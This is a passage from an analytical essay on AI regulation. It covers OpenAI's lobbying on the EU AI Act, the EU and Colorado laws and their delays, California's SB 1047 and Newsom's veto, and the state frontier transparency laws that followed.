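OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that people could mistake for a human's. The amendment would have covered GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. OpenAI thought the act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content was enough. The draft also required a new assessment after any substantial modification, and OpenAI wanted to make safety fixes without waiting for one. It accepted that it should undo any fix that caused harm.

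The last group of requests concerned employment and education. According to Perrigo, OpenAI argued that using AI to draft a job description, or exam questions for a person to select from, should not count as high-risk. OpenAI wrote in the white paper that it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person then checked. Suggesting wording is less dangerous, but the audit of open-weight models described earlier suggests that it can still cause harm.

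The European Parliament approved its version of the act on 14 June 2023 as its position for the last round of negotiations. The act became law only in 2024, although Perrigo calls the June version the final text. Parliament's version did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it omitted the amendment about text that seems human-written. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now thought was very much what OpenAI wanted. It instead gave developers of foundation models, the EU's term for large general-purpose models, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, measures against illegal content and disclosure about copyrighted training data. An OpenAI spokesperson told *TIME* that the company had supported this separate category.

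"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. She was largely right about the text, but that does not show that OpenAI's paper caused the changes. Microsoft, Google and the US government had also lobbied for the same general approach. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes American officials who warned that risk-management duties for every general-purpose developer would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, partly because a developer may not know how customers use its model.

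### The remark about leaving Europe

Altman was touring world capitals while the EU negotiations continued. On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI published the essay on superintelligence, he told reporters in London that the company might leave Europe. Perrigo (2023) reported the remark in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, a headline that made it sound firmer than it was. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe* quoted him at greater length. Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply and would cease operating only if it could not, and that there were technical limits to what was possible.

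According to DW (2023), he also told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating", but he backtracked within two days, tweeting that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, had meanwhile accused him of attempting blackmail. OpenAI stayed, and in 2026 its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* promised to keep strengthening the company's compliance with the act.

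### Distant rules and near ones

Critics infer from the two halves of this record that OpenAI wanted regulation only while it was a distant prospect. Leufer, who read the white paper for *TIME*, complained that companies like OpenAI ask politicians to regulate them and boast of their safety work, but refuse when somebody proposes making that work the legal minimum. At the end of the Senate hearing, Blumenthal had similarly described industries that favour rules in general but dislike every specific one, though he thought the willingness to be regulated was genuine this time.

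In OpenAI's defence, its positions were consistent. The company objected to classing a general-purpose model as high-risk regardless of its use. In Washington, Altman also wanted existing laws and sector regulators to deal with current uses, and licences later for much more capable models. Someone who sincerely believed GPT-3 was about as dangerous as other internet software would have written much the same white paper. Hypocrisy is also a little harder to prove because OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman testified.

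This defence works better for some of OpenAI's requests than for others. The American officials' point about limited knowledge of customers is strong for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. But OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, and told the EU that this let it review customers, monitor their applications and stop repeated abuse. With that much oversight, it could have accepted more responsibility for high-risk uses than it did. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model has no comparable way to examine the model's training.

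Altman's London remark is also hard to explain by the objection to high-risk status. SiliconANGLE (2023) connects it with the duties for foundation-model developers that lawmakers had added the month before. Altman had recommended in Washington that such duties fall on developers, and these were far lighter than a licence. But he did not specify in the quoted remark which provisions he had in mind, and OpenAI could have supported the category while finding some of its requirements unworkable.

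The EU episode is weak evidence of bad faith. It is better evidence that OpenAI consistently proposed distinctions that would leave its current products subject to the lighter rules, which it could have done in good faith. The test of the 2023 position would be whether OpenAI still wanted licences once its models were much more capable.

### Licensing after 2023

By 2025, OpenAI was no longer asking for licences, even for a handful of models. In March, its recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the companies, along with relief from state AI laws. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be in the race with other countries if America adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's. Altman replied that it would be disastrous. The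 question was loaded, and his answer did not rule out licences for a handful of models. But OpenAI's 2026 plan, described earlier, includes no power to block a release.

There are legitimate reasons for such a change. Two more years of work on thresholds had shown how hard it is to define which models a licence should cover, and competition from China had become a larger concern in Washington. Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that one danger of a new agency was that it could slow American industry.

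Still, Altman had justified licensing on the grounds that future models would be more powerful, and by 2025 those models were arriving. By that reasoning, the case for a licence should have grown stronger. OpenAI could answer that the models had not yet reached the level he meant, and nobody can refute this because he never specified the level. International limits were easier to keep supporting because no agency existed to impose them, and Altman returned to the idea in 2026.

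## The EU and Colorado AI acts as examples of broad law

The European Union and Colorado each passed a broad AI law in 2024. The EU's AI Act applies in stages, and its main rules on risky uses will not start until December 2027. Colorado's act never took effect because the legislature first replaced it with a lighter one.

### How the EU act sorts AI

The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the act as having four levels of risk. The top level is nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and (since 2 December 2026) apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The bottom level carries no new duties and includes spam filters and the vast majority of other AI in the EU.

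High-risk uses come just below the bans. They include sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and evaluating evidence for the police. Before selling such a system, its developer will have to assess and reduce its risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, make sure that a person can oversee it, and keep records that let the authorities check all this. The classification doesn't depend on training compute, so the small hiring tool described earlier is high-risk. The remaining level requires only disclosure, so companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and must label deepfakes, for example.

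The Commission accepts that existing law gives some protection, but considers it insufficient because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision.

The act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as methods improve.

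*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, places extra duties on developers of these models. They must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. These duties do not amount to licensing, but the Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and order corrective measures. The office can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

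The EU's broad law therefore includes a form of frontier regulation, which covers more than the catastrophic risks in American frontier bills. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### The argument for regulating uses instead

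The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models, and much of the technology industry asked for a return to the original approach. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), issued for 15 trade associations, urged negotiators to regulate high-risk applications, such as those in healthcare, rather than the underlying technology. The European Round Table for Industry (2023) and BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) argued much the same in November.

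The argument for regulating uses is that a model's risk depends on what somebody builds with it, and the builder knows more about that than the model's developer. Rules on uses should also last longer, because "deciding who gets a loan" will mean the same thing in ten years, while any definition of a powerful model soon becomes outdated. DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement from 33 trade bodies, objected that nobody could measure whether a foundation model was "very capable".

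Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, compared models to the programming language C. People can use C to write malware, he said, but governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C (quoted in Willison, 2023). A month earlier, he had said that those who build applications, not startups that build models, were responsible for safety (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023).

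This position is the opposite of frontier-only regulation. Someone could hold both views at different times for good reasons, but the arguments conflict, because if models are neutral tools like the programming language C, a law that singles out the largest ones is a mistake.

France, Germany and Italy took Mistral's side in a paper they circulated on 18 November 2023, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets, with sanctions possible only after repeated breaches. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under this proposal the act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Meyer thought the governments' motives were probably domestic. Germany was promoting the German developer Aleph Alpha,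 and Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying.

The American companies' positions varied more. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that obtained lobbying papers through freedom-of-information requests, reports that Microsoft asked in March for rules on applications rather than the technology, as OpenAI had earlier. In October negotiators were discussing a top tier for very capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft then asked them to regulate only the most capable models, in a paper dated four days before the press reported the idea. Google wanted the act to cover only the most capable models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. It later asked negotiators to reject the top tier, which it compared to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing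 the car.

Microsoft's change of position is the clearest sign in this record that a company was acting tactically. In seven months it went from supporting regulation of AI uses to supporting regulation of frontier models only, and either position would have exempted many of its models. Google's comparison to crash tests weakens its request, because crash tests happen before a car goes on sale and the evaluations in Article 55 are the nearest equivalent for a model.

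Mensch's comparison has a similar problem. A programmer who writes malware in C has to know how to write malware, whereas a capable model can supply that knowledge. Mensch said in 2023 that nothing in the behaviour of language models justified changing the rules, but that claim is hard to defend after Claude Mythos Preview. His advice to strengthen networks is easier to defend now, and Britain's cyber agency took a similar view in 2026.

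Regulating only uses faces two further objections. *A law for foundation models*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, argues that general models can learn new tasks and combine fields in ways nobody foresaw, so a list of uses is too static. The second objection is that a flaw in a model reaches every application built on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal forum, gives the example of weak cybersecurity, which one developer could fix more easily than thousands of customers.

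In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A Verfassungsblog post objected that all foundation models should have had to undergo basic safety testing. The industry had failed to keep models out of the act, but most models avoided the heavier duties.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code gives the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of such models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models in the systemic-risk tier.

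Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the early list.

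Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest overreach. This is close to a frontier-only position, because xAI accepts the duties for the most advanced models but objects to the guidance that applies to all models.

A signature is only modest evidence that a company accepts regulation, because the duties apply to everyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU and signing is the easier way to show compliance. Meta and xAI must satisfy the Commission by other means. Still, some signatories had lobbied against such duties two years earlier, which suggests they found the final version tolerable.

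### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment delayed the rules on high-risk uses but did not change when the rules on models start. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the amendment.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
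| General-purpose models, including the systemic-risk tier | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU act's rules for frontier models were always meant to apply a year before its rules on hiring and credit, and the gap has since grown to 28 months. From August 2026 to December 2027, the AI Office can fine a frontier developer for neglecting biological risks, but no authority can use the act's high-risk rules to make the seller of a CV-sorting tool test it for bias. During that period, EU law is closer to frontier-only regulation than its drafters intended, although the act's bans and disclosure duties still apply.

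The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. These standards tell companies what "appropriate" oversight or data quality means in practice, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The bodies missed their first deadline, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gives as April 2025, and a later one in August. According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and late national preparations had also made compliance "heavier than expected".

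Companies had also asked for a two-year pause in an open letter of July 2025, reported in MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Of the three companies in the headline, only Mistral develops general-purpose models. Airbus makes aircraft, and ASML makes chipmaking machines. Mensch had sounded less worried in March, when he told Bertuzzi (2025) that the act was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. Mistral also signed the code of practice within a month of the letter.

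Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the Commission's wider deregulation plans with lobbying papers and concluded that large technology companies had shaped the plans article by article. The match shows that the companies got things they wanted, but the missing standards would have been a problem even without lobbying. The two causes may also overlap. A participant in the standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that big companies have whole teams for it, while few campaign groups can spare the time. That gives companies influence over what the standards contain, though committees can also be slow without that influence.

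The Omnibus loosened parts of the act, but it also added the ban on nudification apps and strengthened the AI Office. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but A&O Shearman (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates instead. As the law stands, the high-risk rules will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

The delay supports the displacement reading less than it appears to from the dates alone. Frontier rules arrived first partly because experts could write one code for a few similar companies less than a year after the act entered into force, while the high-risk rules cover uses as different as exam scoring and border control. This gives some support to the concentration reading, whose proponents argue that a narrow law is easier to put into practice.

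### Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, it covered any system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The act also required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. People affected had rights to notice, correction and appeal, but only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

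Businesses objected to the act's wide scope, its cost and the uncertainty about what compliance meant (Byte Back 2026). According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid Colorado. Governor Jared Polis shared some of these doubts. He signed the act "with reservations" and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor 2026). Legislators could not agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

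The website Enterprise DNA reports that xAI, a frontier developer, challenged the Colorado act on constitutional grounds, that the US Department of Justice joined the challenge, and that a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes it as having broad bipartisan support.

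Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the retreat to federal efforts to preempt state AI law and to the EU's agreement to delay its own act. Federal pressure is a plausible cause. The EU agreement came only a week before Polis signed, so it can hardly have prompted the committee that recommended the changes, although the Commission had proposed a delay months earlier.

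The replacement law still regulates uses of AI. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, and Morrison Foerster (2026) considers its reach broad. But its duties are much lighter. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the duty of care and annual impact assessments are gone, while disclosure and record-keeping remain, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

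As of December 2026, Colorado's broad AI law has not yet taken effect. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's case could delay it. LawFuel adds that enforcement depends on rules that the attorney general must first write.

xAI accepted the EU's safety chapter for frontier models and sued to stop a state law about hiring and housing. This fits the displacement reading fairly well, but it also fits a sincere belief that only the most powerful models need new rules. Either way, Colorado legislators spent two years trying to repair their broad law, then replaced it with a weaker broad law rather than a frontier statute.

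### Cost, vagueness and overlap

Small firms are most at risk from broad law because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to company size. DigitalEurope, citing a study for the Commission, warned that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. A frontier developer could easily afford the same amount, but for the smaller firm it comes to more than €6,000 per employee.

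Much of the reply is that many firms would not face such costs. The act puts no new duties on most AI systems, and the Omnibus extended some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The industry's preferred alternative could also make the problem worse. If developers of foundation models have few duties beyond transparency, as DigitalEurope recommended, more of the compliance work falls on the small companies that build on their models.

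Vagueness is a more serious problem. A company in Colorado would have had to judge whether its software was a "substantial factor" in a decision and whether its care was "reasonable", with no past cases to guide it. In Brussels, Uber objected to treating every AI system used in employment as high-risk regardless of the individual case. But exceptions cause problems too. In October 2023 EU negotiators agreed in principle to let companies assess for themselves whether a system in a high-risk area posed a significant risk. Parliament's own lawyers warned that this gave companies wide discretion, and New York's experience of null compliance suggests that many would decide they were exempt.

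Courts apply standards of reasonable care in many other areas, and official guidance can make them clearer. Colorado's original act made rules providing such guidance optional, and its replacement makes them mandatory. The legislature could have required the rules and kept the duty of care. However, the EU's missing standards show that guidance for so many different uses can take years, leaving companies unable to plan around it in the meantime.

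The third complaint is that broad law duplicates rules that companies already follow. A medical device that contains AI, for example, must satisfy both device law and the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that during the 2026 negotiations, Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany wanted lighter rules for industrial AI, and Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, replied that moving such products wholly under sector law would split one framework into twelve. As a compromise, the Omnibus now lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

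That solution works for machines and medical devices, which already have detailed safety rules and are checked against them before sale. It works less well for hiring, where existing law mostly leaves victims to discover bias themselves. Colorado's first act would have required employers to look for it through impact assessments. Under the replacement, rejected applicants should at least learn that software influenced the decision, but the act no longer requires employers to assess the software for discrimination every year.

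## California's SB 1047, a frontier-only bill opposed by OpenAI, Google and Meta

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill close to what Altman had described to the US Senate a year earlier. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, set binding rules only for developers of the largest models and dealt only with catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

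### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were not yet known to exist.

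The cost condition would have made the bill narrower over time, because $100 million would buy more computation as prices fell. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold could have risen only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

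The bill's term for catastrophes was "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Damage on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision, by conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The developer's main duties followed the life of a model:

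- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms.
- Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records that would let others repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Every year, starting in 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor and publish the report, with redactions. A senior officer also had to sign a statement of compliance.
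- It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), to the state's attorney general.

SB 1047 left developers to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could challenge that decision in court. The bill did not require a license. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) contrasted this approach with the more invasive licensing that Altman had recommended.

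The whistleblower provision applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. Employees could report concerns to the state if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and their employer had broken no law. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the provision in their long letters to lawmakers (Local News Matters, 2024).

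For a violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. California courts could also award damages, which could be enormous after a catastrophe.

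The bill would have added to existing legal duties without replacing them. It would have changed nothing for the small hiring tool described earlier.

### What the August amendments removed

An earlier version was considerably tougher. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups behind the bill, lists the changes. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency, overseen by a nine-member board. He removed perjury charges for false safety certifications and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The amendments also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning,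 the duty to publish protocols and audit reports, and binding rules for auditors.

Several of these changes matched requests from Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised support if Wiener accepted all its amendments. Under its proposal, each company would write its own protocol, and the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

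This proposal fits poorly with the argument from irreversibility, because the heaviest penalties would apply only after a disaster. The prospect of liability gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand, but that reason is weakest for harms too large for any company to pay for.

Anthropic did not get some of the changes it had requested: 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protection, an end to the identity checks that cloud providers would have to make on large customers, and a rule that the agency could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Even so, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden, but its remaining worries included the audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before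 any harm had occurred.

### A matter for Washington

OpenAI objected to regulation by a state rather than the federal government. In a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle weapons risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for the few people who understand the subject. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

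Wiener answered calls to leave AI regulation to the federal government by saying that Congress had passed no major technology law in decades apart from the TikTok ban, and that California had often acted in its absence, for example on data privacy. Anthropic accepted that federal rules might be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Members of Congress were still circulating a draft in June 2026, which supports both views. SB 1047 would also have given way to any federal law that preempted it.

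Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians. But the text was less clear, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out. The bill did not mention doing business in California, and the firm argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The final version still had no wording about doing business in the state, though it would have been easy to add.

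### Open-weight models

Meta had the most to lose from the bill because its Llama models were open-weight. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta vice president Rob Sherman objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman argued that developers would be liable for misuse they could not prevent, so fewer would publish their models, leaving only a handful in the market. Mozilla (2024), together with the open-source groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, also raised concerns about the bill's effect on open source, so Meta's commercial interest alone does not explain the objection.

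The sponsors answered that a developer needed to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not others, and would be responsible only for harm its model had caused or materially enabled. Suppose someone downloads a covered model, spends $10,000 removing its refusals and uses it to attack a power grid. Under the final bill, that person is not a developer, and neither is a startup that adapts the same model for customer service. The company that published the model could be liable if the model materially helped the attacker and the company had not taken reasonable care.

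This protects people who build on open models much better than it protects those who release them. Meta could not recall a published model, so in doubtful cases it would have had a reason to keep the weights private. That would hurt startups and researchers, but it is hard to avoid in any law meant to prevent irreversible harm, because publishing the weights is itself irreversible.

### Uncertain liability

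Sherman also objected to a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar point about the earlier version, arguing that without agreed measures of AI safety, a company could not know what "reasonable assurance" meant, and its officers would be guessing under penalty of perjury. Opponents sometimes exaggerated the criminal risk. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes a letter organised by Y Combinator, a startup investor, claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury requires a wilful falsehood, as Andreessen Horowitz's own letter acknowledged.

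The amendments removed the perjury clause and the "assurance" standard, but the California Chamber of Commerce still insisted in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that clarification could not fix the bill. In its veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of liability "regardless of culpability". That complaint is hard to reconcile with a duty of reasonable care, under which a careful developer is not at fault.

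A more serious objection remained, which was that a judge would have had to decide what reasonable care meant for a technology whose own developers disagreed about it. The bill offered some help by making it relevant how good a developer's protocol was and how it compared with those of similar companies. Wiener noted that federal draft guidance had appeared in July, and argued that a legislature would never act if it waited for complete standards. House Science Committee Democrats replied after the amendments that standards and evaluations were still significantly underdeveloped. They were right about the science, but the EU's delayed high-risk rules support Wiener's point about waiting.

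### Models or uses

Andreessen Horowitz also opposed regulating developers at all. It argued that American law usually leaves companies free to invent and regulates a technology when it reaches consumers, and that making bioweapons or launching large cyberattacks is already a crime.

Anthropic gave the better reply in its July letter. Nobody blames a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. Criminal law alone does not impose that duty, since it punishes the attacker and gives the developer little reason to spend money on prevention.

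Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected for a different reason. She thought the bill addressed hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered that California considers bills one at a time, and listed nine others on AI. One of them, AB 2930 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required impact assessments from developers and users of automated decision tools, including the hiring tool.

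In its letter, OpenAI named bias in hiring as a suitable subject for state law. Yet according to KQED, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the technology companies that lobbied against Bauer-Kahan's bill in the same session. Nearly 100 companies from other industries also opposed the bill, and it failed. OpenAI may have objected only to particular clauses. But some of the same companies opposed both this broad bill and the narrower SB 1047, and neither became law, so this was not a simple case of a narrow bill displacing a broad one.

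### Whose earlier calls the opposition undermines

In 2023, Altman asked Congress for safety tests, independent audits and exemptions for smaller developers. SB 1047 contained all of these and left out the licence, the most burdensome part of his proposal. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, that his request was insincere. He had asked for a federal agency, and OpenAI may sincerely have wanted one national rule instead of fifty state ones.

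That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had pressed for a comparable federal bill. The three bills it endorsed in the letter would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed duties on the company. It also supported President Biden's executive order, whose reporting duties were binding but much lighter than SB 1047's requirements.

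There is less evidence about the other opponents. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. It had already resisted special duties for the most capable models in talks in Brussels. Meta's defence of open weights suited its business and is consistent with its later refusal to sign the EU's code. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition was consistent with its earlier argument against regulating developers at all.

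Anthropic has a better record on the bill than OpenAI, since it ended up mildly in favour of a binding law that would cover its own models, although it first helped to weaken that law. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, went further, posting on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. His rivalry with OpenAI and criticism of it may have made the decision easier, but the law would have bound xAI too. His position is also consistent with xAI's later choices in the EU and Colorado.

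### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected instead to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so that a large model would face strict standards even for the most basic functions.

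The point about small models is a good one, given the fixed $100 million minimum. But the natural remedy is to test models for dangerous abilities or lower the minimum, and Newsom proposed neither. The bill's failure to cover smaller models is also a poor reason to have no rules for larger ones.

Newsom's criterion, the setting in which AI is used, works for hiring or medicine, where the harm depends on what the software is deciding, but not for the harms in SB 1047. Somebody planning a cyberattack can use an ordinary chatbot at home, which would not usually count as a high-risk setting. The same model can write recipes and find software flaws, and nobody knows before release which a user will ask for, so the developer has to test it by then. Newsom's criterion would have produced a law closer to Colorado's and left the catastrophic risks he acknowledged largely unaddressed.

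He had also given a more commercial reason earlier in September, when he told a Salesforce conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", CBS News reported. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but it is unclear from the message how much commercial concerns influenced his decision.

Newsom then asked three experts to advise the state on AI rules. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had supported it (The Markup, 2024). The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took no position on any bill, but called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. He told Route Fifty, in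 *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), that he had tried one approach, got a veto and tried another.

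## State transparency laws for frontier developers

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three are frontier-only laws, and much of their wording is identical. They require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. None of them creates new liability for a catastrophe or lets a state block a release because the model is dangerous.

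### From liability to disclosure

The new approach came largely from the experts Newsom consulted after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that harms such as scams and bias were well established, but that experts disagreed about whether AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control were months or decades away. The group therefore recommended policies that would produce better evidence. It pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden or misrepresented dangers found in their own research, though it did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. AI developers know more about their products than anyone else does, so the group wanted them to share that knowledge and let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

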